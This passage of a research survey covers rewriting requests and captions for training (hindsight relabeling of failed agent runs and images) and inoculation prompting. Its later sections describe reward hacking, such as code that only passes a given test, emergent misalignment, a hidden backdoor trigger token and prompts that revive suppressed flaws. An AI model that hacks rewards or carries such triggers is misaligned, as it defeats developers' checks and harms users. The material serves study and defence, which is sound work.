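The paper's appendix doesn't resolve this conflict. It proves that the new loss equals the DPO loss when both captions are identical, but the problem only arises when they differ. For different captions, it assumes a preference between whole combinations of caption and picture, an idea from Joint Preference Optimization. For that work, Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to judge each response against its own request. But the people who chose pictures for Pick-a-Pic judged both against the user's prompt and never saw the new captions. If someone asked for a red bicycle and rejected a picture of a blue one, that doesn't show that they would consider it a bad picture of a blue bicycle.

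According to another argument in the appendix, an accurate caption for the disliked picture helps because it lowers the network's error on that picture. But the printed loss falls when that error rises, so by this reasoning an accurate caption would raise the loss. The matching argument for the preferred picture contains two sign errors, but they cancel, and its conclusion that a better caption lowers the loss is correct.

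The captions of disliked pictures were not very accurate, which may have limited the harm. LLaVA had to describe each picture in light of the user's prompt, and its captions for the disliked pictures had a CLIP score of 26.5, barely above the prompt's 25.4. When LLaVA didn't see the prompt, the score rose to 28.3, but the hybrid trained on those captions did only about as well as Diffusion-DPO on GenEval. Saeidi and colleagues attribute this to captions that differ too much from users' prompts. The conflict may also explain this, since discouraging a picture does more harm when its caption describes it correctly.

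### Corrections that bring in a sunset

A rewritten caption can also guide a generator that is still trained on the user's original prompt. A vision model examines a failed picture and rewrites the prompt to make the missed requirement more explicit. A copy of the generator, called the teacher, receives the rewritten prompt. The generator being trained, called the student, receives only the original prompt and learns to match the teacher's predictions.

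*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) reports that the student mostly learns the details the critic adds when rewriting a prompt, rather than the correction. In one example, a user asks for four brown monkeys and gets three. The prompt already says "four", so correcting that word would change nothing. The critic writes a longer prompt, with four monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light, and the student learns the sunset along with the number. In the paper's experiments, the critic expanded prompts from a median of 10 words to between 22 and 25, and added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested in 59% to 74% of cases.

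To measure the effect, the researchers told the critic to include a sunset in every rewrite. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share of test pictures with a sunset rose from 2% to 82%, although the test prompts didn't ask for one.

Their solution, Hindsight Twins, uses the critic's prompt twice. One version contains the correction and the other contains the error: four monkeys on a log at sunset, and three monkeys on a log at sunset. The second is a hindsight-relabeled prompt, since the failed picture satisfies it. If $v(x)$ is the teacher's prediction under prompt $x$, the student learns to predict

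$$v(x_{\text{user}}) + \lambda w\,\big[v(x_{\text{four}}) - v(x_{\text{three}})\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $w$ gives it more weight at high noise, when the layout of the picture takes shape. Both twins contain the log and the sunset, so subtraction largely removes them and leaves the difference between three and four. Changing one word also changes how the text encoder represents the words around it, which can interfere with this cancellation, so the researchers copy the representations of the shared words from one twin to the other wherever the encoder allows it.

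The table shows scores on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, with the ordinary critic. The "user's wording" row contrasts the user's prompt with a version edited to describe the failed picture, such as "three brown monkeys". The "mixed wording" row contrasts the critic's long prompt with that short edited version.

| Training | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein |
|---|---|---|---|
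| None | 33.9 | 19.6 | 23.5 |
| Match the teacher directly | 34.8 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Contrast in the user's wording | 42.0 | 24.7 | 5.4 |
| Contrast in mixed wording | 41.9 | 28.5 | 22.4 |
| Hindsight Twins | 44.7 | 27.5 | 26.3 |

These scores are for the generators at the end of training. When the researchers averaged each generator's parameters over training, Hindsight Twins overtook mixed wording on Stable Diffusion (30.7 against 29.1) but fell behind it on FLUX (25.4 against 27.3). The contrast in the user's wording, which adds no scenery and is the closest of these methods to Text Preference Optimization, worked well on one generator but made another collapse.

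When the critic favored sunsets, Hindsight Twins kept them to between 1% and 2.4% of pictures, about the same as before training. The researchers then added back part of what the subtraction removes, at a quarter of the strength that gives the mixed-wording contrast. Sunsets then appeared in 95% of Stable Diffusion's pictures, but its GenEval2 score fell only from 30.2 to 28.2, still well above the 19.6 before training. GenEval2 doesn't penalize unrequested lighting, so the score alone would have made this generator look like a clear improvement.

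## How do agents learn from tasks they were not asked to do?

An agent takes many steps and can accomplish something at each one, so a failed run may fit several different requests, whereas a failed picture usually fits a slightly different caption. Long tasks also produce more failures to reuse, since one wrong step can make the whole run fail.

Suppose someone asks a household robot to put a clean mug on the desk, and it does this:

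| Step | Action | Needed to put a clean bowl on the desk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the countertop | Yes |
| 2 | Take a bowl | Yes |
| 3 | Go to the fridge | No |
| 4 | Open the fridge | No |
| 5 | Go to the sink | Yes |
| 6 | Wash the bowl | Yes |
| 7 | Go to the desk | Yes |
| 8 | Put the bowl on the desk | Yes |

The robot brought a bowl instead of a mug, so the run fails. If the request is changed to "put a clean bowl on the desk", the same run succeeds, though it includes a detour that leaves the fridge open. The run contains examples of washing an object and taking it to the desk, which the original task also requires, but no example of finding a mug.

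### Listing every goal a run achieved

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), which trains an agent on such runs alongside expert demonstrations. At each training step, the agent attempts 18 tasks. A larger language model then reads each run, keeps track of where the agent is and what it is holding, and lists every goal the agent achieved. For each goal, HSL keeps the run up to the step that achieved it. HSL relabels successful runs too, since an agent often achieves other goals on the way to the assigned one. In the example, the robot also achieved "put a bowl on the desk", which didn't require washing.

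HSL uses two techniques to avoid teaching detours. The larger model marks each action as needed for the new goal ($z_t = 1$) or not ($z_t = 0$), and the training loss skips the unneeded ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x', h_t)$$

Here $x'$ is the rewritten request, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $h_t$ is everything that happened before it. HSL also samples some runs more often than others. A run with $n$ needed actions out of $T$ gets the weight

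$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n$$

which favors long tasks done efficiently. The bowl run has a weight of 4.8. Without the detour it would be 6, and with six needed actions out of 20 it would be 2.3.

Masking keeps the agent from copying the detour but doesn't show it the right action. After step 2, the robot should go straight to the sink, but this run only shows it going there from an open fridge. The agent has to learn the direct route from other runs or from the demonstrations, which make up 70% of the weight in HSL's loss.

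Li and colleagues tested HSL on a small agent, Llama-3.2-1B, with Llama-3.3-70B as the relabeler. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation. In PlanCraft, it crafts items in Minecraft, and in WebShop, it buys a product that fits a description. The table shows success rates for ALFWorld and PlanCraft, and a score that allows partial credit for WebShop. The ALFWorld and WebShop results are averages over three training runs.

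| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| Demonstrations and HSL | 93.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| DPO and HSL | 92.9 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| Agent's own successes | 69.1 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 62.8 |

The gains are largest on ALFWorld, where a run can achieve several goals, and smallest on WebShop, where it can achieve only one. The larger model's skill at household tasks doesn't explain the gains, because when that model, Llama-3.3-70B, acted as the agent, it completed only 34% of tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones. It was much better at recognizing what another agent had done. Li and colleagues checked 200 relabeled runs by hand and found 180 correct.

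### What happens without the mask

Li and colleagues also tested HSL on ALFWorld with its parts removed one at a time, using either 800 demonstrations or the full set of more than 3,200. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Training | 800, familiar rooms | 800, new rooms | Full set, familiar rooms | Full set, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.9 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 |
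| Full HSL | 85.0 | 83.6 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| No masking | 62.9 | 58.2 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| No reweighting | 82.1 | 80.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Only the final goals of failed runs | 79.3 | 67.9 | 75.7 | 70.2 |

With 800 demonstrations, HSL beat ordinary training on the full set, but almost all of that benefit disappeared without masking. A weak agent wanders back and forth, and copying the wandering apparently cancels out what it learns from the useful steps.

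Relabeling only the final goals of failed runs, as earlier methods did, helped when demonstrations were scarce, but with the full set of demonstrations it scored lower than no relabeling. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent fails less often and so leaves fewer runs to relabel, which explains a smaller gain but not the lower score.

The relabeled goals use the same six templates as ALFWorld's own tasks, so they look like real requests, but they occur in different proportions. Placing one object is the most common goal because it is easy to achieve by accident. Placing two objects is about as common as placing one in the demonstrations, but only half as common in the relabeled data. Examining an object under a lamp makes up less than 5% of the relabeled goals. With 800 demonstrations, the agent succeeded every time at placing one object but only 55% of the time at examining one.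 Relabeling helps least with tasks the agent rarely completes by accident, and reweighting by length doesn't fully correct this.

Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far the agent's choices differ from an expert's. One term is $2(T-1)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the average difference between the relabeled actions and the expert's. With ALFWorld's limit of 40 steps, this term exceeds 1, the largest possible difference, when $\delta$ is above about 0.013. The bound gives a reason to mask unneeded actions, but it can't guarantee good performance with realistic data.

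Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, train an agent to follow instructions through photorealistic buildings. If the agent takes a wrong turn, a vision model writes a new instruction for the entire path, including the wrong turn, so that every step correctly follows it. A human-written example in the prompt keeps the style close to real instructions, and labels that match the images poorly get less weight. Few people would request the detour, but the agent can still learn from it what "turn left at the sofa" looks like.

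### One new prompt for a failed run

ALFWorld has a short list of possible goals, but a web agent can do almost anything. *AgentHER* therefore has a language model write each new request freely, in four stages:

1. A classifier assigns the failure to one of six types, such as an incomplete task or a tool error, and rates its severity. AgentHER discards runs with serious reasoning errors and runs that found nothing useful.
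2. A second step extracts what the agent achieved, using only what appeared on its screen or came back from its tools.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes the new request and Qwen2.5-72B checks it. Both must give it a confidence score of at least 0.5, and there are up to three attempts.
4. AgentHER turns the accepted pairs into training data.

The published algorithm has an exception to the rule that both models must agree. If no attempt passes, it can accept a request that GPT-4o-mini itself rated between 0.4 and 0.5, without showing it to the other model.

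AgentHER builds its preference pairs from one run $y$ and two requests, the rewritten $x'$ and the original $x$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -w \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x',y) - s_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

where $w$ is lower for more serious failures and $s_\theta$ is the log-probability the run has gained since training began. This is a request-side comparison, so the partition functions don't cancel. It also makes the whole run less likely under the original request, including the steps that were right. In the mug example, it would discourage the robot from going to the sink when asked for a clean mug.

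The main test used WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites such as a shop and a forum. GPT-3.5 produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on 612 tasks, and AgentHER accepted 2,144 of the failures. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then did on 200 other tasks.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
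| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random requests | 20.4% |
| AgentHER without the confidence threshold | 22.3% |
| AgentHER without preference pairs | 24.0% |
| Full AgentHER | 26.5% |

AgentHER scores 8.7 points higher than training on successes alone. Pairing the failed runs with random requests still gains 2.6 points. A run on a website shows how to search, filter and read pages whatever request it is paired with, so part of the gain may come from practice with websites. The other 6.1 points depend on requests that match the runs. This split is approximate because the test has only 200 tasks, so 2.6 points is about five tasks.

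The gains were similar for larger models, including GPT-4o, which rose from 22.3% with successes alone to 29.9%. Repeating the process with the improved agent's own failures added only 1.7 points over two more rounds, and the share of runs that AgentHER accepted fell from 71.5% to 66.0%, apparently because a better agent's failures are harder to relabel.

AgentHER gives a whole run less weight when the failure was more serious, but it doesn't mask individual actions. If it accepted the bowl run, the agent would learn the trip to the fridge along with the rest.

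The new requests covered 14 of 18 kinds of task, while the successful runs covered 11. The paper presents the difference between the two sets as evidence that the new requests add variety. But it also means that the request distribution has shifted, and comparing the new requests with the agent's successes doesn't show how close those requests are to what users want.

### How often is the new request wrong?

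Three annotators checked 200 of AgentHER's rewritten WebArena requests. They judged 94.1% of the requests that passed GPT-4o-mini's threshold to be valid, and 97.1% of those that both models accepted. On ToolBench, a test of tool use, the figure for requests that both models accepted was 96.0%. Using Qwen for both roles gave 95.6% on WebArena, so checking with a different model may catch errors that repeating the check with the same model misses.

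The second judge has a small benefit in absolute terms. The percentages correspond to 10 errors among 169 requests with one judge and 4 among 137 with two. If the 137 are a subset of the 169, the second judge removed 6 bad requests and 26 good ones. Losing those good requests may be acceptable when failed runs are plentiful.

One of the paper's examples of an accepted request looks wrong. A user wanted a list of a software project's open issues that had not been updated in 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for recently updated ones and got 8, then reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". The three issues it filtered out were therefore the ones the user wanted. AgentHER changed the request to a list of all open issues with their labels and dates. Both models accepted the new request because the 11 issues appear in the run, but the agent's final answer, at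 least as the paper summarizes it, mentions only 8 issues and lists none of them.

Mistakes by HSL's relabeler can also teach an agent to stop too soon. In one run, the agent cooled a tomato using the fridge but never put it inside. The relabeler recorded the goal as "put a cool tomato in fridge", so the agent learned to end that task one step early.

Independent tests of model judges give lower figures than AgentHER's. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. When the best judge called a run successful, it was right 69.8% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, the model that writes AgentHER's requests, was right about 61% to 65% of the time. A later test on the same benchmark, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), found that newer language models were right 77% to 89% of the time but recognized only 35% to 65% of the successes.

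These figures are consistent with AgentHER's 97% because the tasks differ. In these tests, a judge decides whether an agent did what a user asked, and agents often fail. A relabeler writes the request to fit the run, so most requests are valid before any filtering. The annotators' figures imply that about 171 of the 200 were valid at that stage.

Judges also make systematic mistakes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that they rely on signs such as a confident closing message instead of checking what changed. On phone tasks, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that some judges look mainly at the last screenshot and miss things the agent achieved earlier. In relabeling, crediting the agent with a goal it didn't reach does more harm than missing one it did, because false credit teaches the agent something wrong instead of only wasting data.

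Harmful steps are the hardest to detect. Lù and colleagues asked judges whether an agent had done anything unnecessary that could have side effects, such as buying extra products. According to the experts, only about 7% of the runs that GPT-4o-mini flagged had this problem. The newer judges in *To Jev or Not to Jev* still did poorly on side effects, scoring 27% to 34% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Most of them scored between 84% and 90% on pointless repetition. Filters should therefore catch repetition, such as reopening the same drawer, more reliably than side effects, such as leaving the fridge open.

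Relabeling can also turn a harmful result into a goal. If a user asks for one product and the agent buys three, a relabeler can write a request for all three. Li and colleagues acknowledge that accidental goals may be worthless or malicious, and suggest comparing them with the user's request and filtering out the dangerous ones, which HSL doesn't do yet.

### Opening a microwave to learn to close it

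*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* presents LfH, a method that relabels runs by vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. LfH adds the relabeled data to GRPO. GRPO compares several attempts at the same instruction, so the robot learns nothing from them if they all fail.

LfH then picks one failed attempt and shows the video to a vision-language model. The model writes an instruction that matches what the robot did, or outputs "Nothing" if the robot never touched an object. LfH scores every attempt in the group against that instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the model is uncertain. For example, a robot might be told to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead in three of eight attempts. If the new instruction is "put the tape in the bowl", GRPO makes the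 actions in those three attempts more likely, with a weight of about 1.3, and the actions in the other five less likely, with a weight of about 0.8. An attempt with wasted movements gets the same reward as a direct one, so LfH doesn't train the robot to avoid detours.

In one simulation, a robot was told to close a microwave and never succeeded at first. The rewritten instructions included "Put the mug inside the microwave" and "Pull the microwave door open", the opposite of the task. The success rate stayed at zero with GRPO alone, but LfH raised it to 60% after 60 training steps and eventually to 94%. By then, the robot no longer went for the mug when told to close the microwave, so learning the other tasks had not made it confuse them with the original one.

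This depended on matching each instruction to the right behavior. When the researchers shuffled the new instructions among groups but kept the same rewards, success fell from 94% to 0%. Random requests still helped in AgentHER, perhaps because its agent is trained by copying mostly sensible actions and also sees real successes, while this robot started with no successes at its task.

On a wider set of simulated tasks, LfH matched GRPO's best performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a physical robot, LfH raised success on the green-container task from 0% to 56% after 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. Those percentages are consistent with 18 and 7 successes in 32 test attempts, and the researchers trained each method only once. The robot was tested on the same task it had failed, whereas the tests of HSL and AgentHER used new tasks of the same general kind.

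They also adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, which trains the agent to imitate relabeled runs, to one group of simulated tasks. After 20 steps, its success rate was 1.5%, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for LfH. HSL also trains the agent to imitate relabeled runs, but its loss includes expert demonstrations, which probably keep the agent from drifting.

The model can still write the wrong instruction when relabeling. In one example, the robot's task was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the new instruction was to pour the bottle's contents into the bowl, which apparently never happened. The same model writes the instruction and scores the attempts, so it may repeat the mistake when scoring. Removing either the "Nothing" or the "unsure" option reduced LfH's gains.

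### Writing the lessons down

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani et al., 2025) uses relabeling without training the agent. BREW has a language model write lessons from past runs into a set of documents, which the agent consults during later tasks. A failed run normally yields a warning, such as "check that the object is a mug before washing it". If the run counts as a success at another task, it can instead yield an instruction, such as "to clean an object, take it to the sink".

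BREW has the agent attempt the new task from scratch and a grader score that attempt, rather than assuming that the failed run satisfies the task. About half of the failures become successes this way. The new attempt can skip detours in the failed run, and an agent that reached a goal by luck is less likely to reach it again. But the response changes along with the request, so this is no longer pure relabeling. Grading may also be harder, because invented tasks lack the scripts for checking results that come with the benchmark's own tasks.

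The table shows success rates on computer use (OSWorld), customer service (τ²-Bench) and spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench).

| Documents | OSWorld, with o3 | OSWorld, with GPT-5.2 | τ²-Bench | SpreadsheetBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 63.0 | 56.6 | 44.3 |
| BREW without relabeling | 56.8 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 46.8 |
| BREW with relabeling | 61.7 | 68.3 | 62.5 | 48.5 |

Relabeling adds between 1.7 and 4.9 points. It requires about 40% more model calls while BREW writes the documents, but this happens only once.

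With relabeling, success on the tasks that supplied the lessons rose from 78% to 84% on OSWorld but fell from 78% to 73% on τ²-Bench and from 83% to 77% on SpreadsheetBench. Each benchmark had only 20 or 30 such tasks, so the changes could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that lessons from invented tasks are more general, so they help with new requests but take up space that advice about the original tasks could have filled.

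## What happens when the rewritten request asks for the unwanted behaviour?

Training examples are often good in one way and bad in another. Suppose a coding exercise asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers, and its only test checks that the list 1, 2, 3 gives 6. A response that always returns 6 passes the test but fails for almost every other list. It is valid code in the right format, so a model can learn from it. But a model that trains on many such responses also learns reward hacking, getting a high score without doing the task.

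Inoculation prompting keeps a flawed response and edits the training prompt to request the flaw. For example, if the response is code that only works on the provided test case, the prompt gains the sentence "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When the trained model later receives ordinary prompts without that sentence, it cheats less than it would have after training on the unedited prompts. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling also asks for "a wrong answer", but it does so to get some use out of failures, while inoculation prompting is meant to keep the flaw out of responses to the original request.

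### Four flaws and the prompts that ask for them

Two teams had the same idea and published it in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned small models on data that combined a useful skill with a flaw. They also measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the flaw before training. The last column shows the correlation between this measurement and the prompt's protective effect, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

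| Skill | Flaw | Example of an added sentence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Works only for the given test | "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Rates reviews higher if they mention ambiance | "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Agrees with whatever the user proposes | "Behave as if the above solution is correct" | 0.57 |
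| Replying persuasively on Reddit | Insults people | "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post" | 0.69 |

In one coding experiment, every training response was a hack. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still did better on ordinary requests than it had before training, probably because it had learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions. All four prompts worked better than training on the unedited data and then asking for a general solution at test time. For restaurant reviews, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data.

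A difference between the training and test prompts isn't enough to explain these results. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write C#, did much worse than requests for the hack. Sentences that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance also did much worse.

The correlations let developers test prompts on the starting model without a training run for each one, but they are far from a guarantee that a prompt will work. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt much less effective. Prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong solutions.

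### Why asking for a flaw can keep it out

Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. If the prompt already leads the model to expect a flaw, the flaw causes little error, and training does less to make it a default. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. To test it, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, with a prompt that asked for one of the two traits.

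With the neutral test prompt "Be concise", the model that had been asked for Spanish gave 75% of its answers in capitalized English, and the model that had been asked for capitals gave 96% of its answers in ordinary Spanish. No training answer had either combination. The 75% figure fell to 35% when the test prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught the model that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" for this training, it answered in German as Bob too. Without the first stage, "You are Alice" also failed to stop German from spreading to other prompts. The prompt seems to work because of what the model already associates with it.

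Wichers and colleagues express the idea as a formula. Let $T_0(x)$ be how strongly the starting model shows a trait under the original request $x$, and $T_1(x)$ how strongly it does so after training on the rewritten request $x'$. If the training responses show the trait at level $T^*$ and the model learns to match them, then

$$T_1(x) - T_0(x) = k\,\big[T^* - T_0(x')\big]$$

The bracketed term is how much the model still has to learn under the rewritten request, and $k$ is the share of that learning that carries over to the original request. In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was usually close to 1.

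Suppose the starting model hacks 5% of the time, 95% of the training responses hack, and $k = 1$. Training on the original request raises the model's rate to 95%. If an inoculation prompt makes the starting model hack 80% of the time, training adds only 15 points, so the rate on ordinary requests rises to 20%. An unrelated instruction leaves the starting rate at 5%, so training adds 90 points.

Some results don't fit this pattern. None of the prompts made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the coding experiment hack before training, yet they still protected it. The model may have learned to hack only when the prompt asked for it, which would make $k$ small. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on lists of numbers from another model that had been told to love owls. This raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favorite animal from 10% to 25%. A prompt about loving birds did not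 prevent the increase, but one about hating owls did, even though it describes the opposite trait.

### Why the same edit can leave a request untaught

The formula also shows why this kind of edit does so little for a constraint that the model can't yet meet. Suppose the model ends with a statement 90% of the time when asked for an explanation of tides that ends with a question, and relabeling changes the request to demand a statement. If the model already meets that demand 98% of the time, training adds only 2 percentage points. The model then ends with a statement 92% of the time when a user asks it to end with a question.

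In both examples, the edit keeps the model's behaviour on the edited point close to where it started. The model therefore still rarely hacks on the coding request, but it also still fails the tides request. What it learns about anything the edit doesn't mention, such as Python syntax or facts about tides, can still carry over to the original request.

To teach the missing constraint, training also needs examples that keep the constraint as the user wrote it. Hindsight instruction Replay and Reverse Preference Optimization can supply these examples. Inoculation doesn't need them if the starting model behaves acceptably.

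### From cheating to general malice

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow flaw can cause much broader misbehaviour, called emergent misalignment. For example, models that learn to write insecure code sometimes start to express hostility toward humans. Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes in art, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Emergent misalignment fell sharply in all three cases.

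The model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt described malice rather than the coding flaw. A prompt about subtle errors in the code also reduced emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no effect.

The same approach can weaken a trigger that an attacker has hidden in the data. In one test, half of the 12,000 examples paired insecure code with a special token in the request. Telling the model during training that it behaved unusually when it saw "an unusual token" greatly reduced the trigger's effect, so a defender doesn't need to know the token or which examples contain it.

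These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studied reinforcement learning in a realistic setting. Models that learned to hack their rewards there also became misaligned in other ways. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a prompt presenting hacking as acceptable reduced this emergent misalignment by 75–90%, even when the model still learned to hack. This may be because hacking with permission isn't a sign of bad intent, so learning to do it is less likely to make the model malicious in general.

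Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the model writes its own training responses, so a prompt that encourages hacking will probably make it hack more often. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) avoid this with recontextualization. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages hacking, then trains on them under a prompt that encourages it. Few responses contain a hack, and if one that does earns a high reward, training reinforces it as a response to a prompt that encourages hacking. Riché and colleagues describe the contrast between the two prompts as strengthening the protection.

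As a side effect, many honest responses are paired with a request to hack. Wichers and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch in supervised fine-tuning by adding inoculation prompts to data without the flaw. The models did about as well at their tasks, but one trained on the Reddit data became worse at following instructions in general.

### Prompts that bring the flaw back

Inoculation can leave a flaw in the model that some prompts still bring out. After Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against emergent misalignment from insecure code, the prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back. The prompt "You write secure code" also did so to some degree, even though it describes the opposite of the training data.

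Riché and colleagues searched for such triggers in three setups. In two of them, the training data paired dangerous advice about extreme sports with a prompt that asked for it. After training, the dangerous behaviour could return when a prompt negated the request ("You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice"), copied its structure, shared its keywords or merely mentioned a job in a sports shop. An evaluation that used only one standard prompt would miss this.

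Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They trained a model on French answers, 95% of them in capitals, with a prompt that asked for capitals. Under a standard assistant prompt, the model scored 11.5 out of 100 for capitals, up from 4.9 before training. Its average score was 31.1 across six other kinds of prompt, none of which asked for capitals.

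Inoculation can also make a model more likely to show the flaw when someone asks for it, as happened with two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of these, a Qwen 2.5 model trained on coding hacks, also complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to code.

Inoculating against an unwanted trait can also weaken a wanted one. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on playful, empathetic answers and inoculated it against playfulness, it learned neither trait. Asking for playful answers already makes them more empathetic, so the model has less empathy left to learn from training. In one setup from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, models were supposed to learn to state their confidence but not to write poetically. Inoculation reduced the poetic style from 67.4 to 16.4, but also reduced statements of confidence from 83.4 to 67.9.

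### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

A prompt can't reliably elicit a flaw if the starting model refuses or doesn't know how to produce it. This probably explains why inoculation did poorly against harmful advice in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments. It lowered the score for capitals from 83.0 to 11.5, but the score for reckless financial advice only from 89.9 to 76.7. Riché and colleagues found that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to get it from models before training.

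Their alternative is an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights that gives the model the flaw directly. It takes three steps:

1. Train the adapter on examples that show only the flaw. These can come from a different subject area.
2. Attach the adapter, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the data that contain both the skill and the flaw.
3. Remove the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

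The first adapter serves the same purpose as the prompt. It already accounts for the flaw during training, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. As a control, Riché and colleagues replaced the first adapter with random weights of the same size, and the protection disappeared.

They tested the method in nine setups, three of which involved flaws that prompts could not reliably elicit. In one of these, a model trained on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher. It was meant to learn French without the cipher, although it never saw an ordinary French word in training. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned French and didn't reliably learn the cipher, but a prompt did not stop it from learning the cipher. Adapters worked well in all three of these setups. Preventative steering, which pushes the model's internal activations toward the flaw during training, worked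 well in two.

Adapters also left fewer unexpected triggers than prompts did. Riché and colleagues found none in the three setups where prompts had left some, and an automated search in two of those setups found no clear evidence of any. This makes sense because users can't type anything that resembles a set of weights.

However, the model learns less of the wanted trait than it does with an inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues tried to fix this with learned gates that turn the first adapter down where it isn't needed. The model then kept more of the wanted trait, but weak triggers appeared in one of the three setups. When the second adapter was gated too, the model kept about as much of the wanted trait as it did after training without protection, but clear triggers appeared in two setups. The average results across all nine setups have wide margins of error, so it is uncertain how much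 adapters improve on the best alternatives. After training with any of these methods, the model could still show the flaw when directly asked for it.

### Showing the model some clean examples

Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose stratified inoculation, which adds the inoculation prompt only to the flawed examples. The method also requires a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the flaw. In the main experiments, these were 5% of the data but were repeated until they made up 25% of the examples seen in training. They appeared with varied prompts that didn't ask for the flaw, including some that told the model to avoid it.

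The table compares this with plain inoculation on data that also contained 5% clean examples. All scores run from 0 to 100. The scores for the wanted trait come from a standard assistant prompt, and those for the flaw are averages over six kinds of prompt that don't ask for it. The last column shows models trained only on clean examples.

| Wanted trait and flaw | Wanted, plain | Wanted, stratified | Flaw, plain | Flaw, stratified | Flaw, clean data |
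|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction, flattery | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French, capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stated confidence, poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Historical context, dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Technical terms, reckless financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Conditional guidance, dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

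Stratified inoculation reduced the flaw in every setup and improved the wanted trait in five. The exception was technical terms, where the wanted trait fell by 7.8 points. In four setups, the flaw still appeared more often than after training on clean data alone, and the difference was largest for financial advice.

Emergent misalignment fell as well, from 28.5% to 12.6% of answers with the financial data, from 11.0% to 2.1% with the sports data, and from 29.3% to 10.6% with the medical data. The financial figure is less reliable because it counts only coherent answers, which made up fewer than 40% of answers after stratified inoculation and about half after plain inoculation.

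The varied prompts account for part of the improvement. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the clean examples just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on all of them, the model showed more of the flaw and less of the wanted trait. Mistakenly sorting flawed examples into the clean set makes the flaw noticeably more common, while mistakenly giving clean examples the inoculation prompt does little harm.

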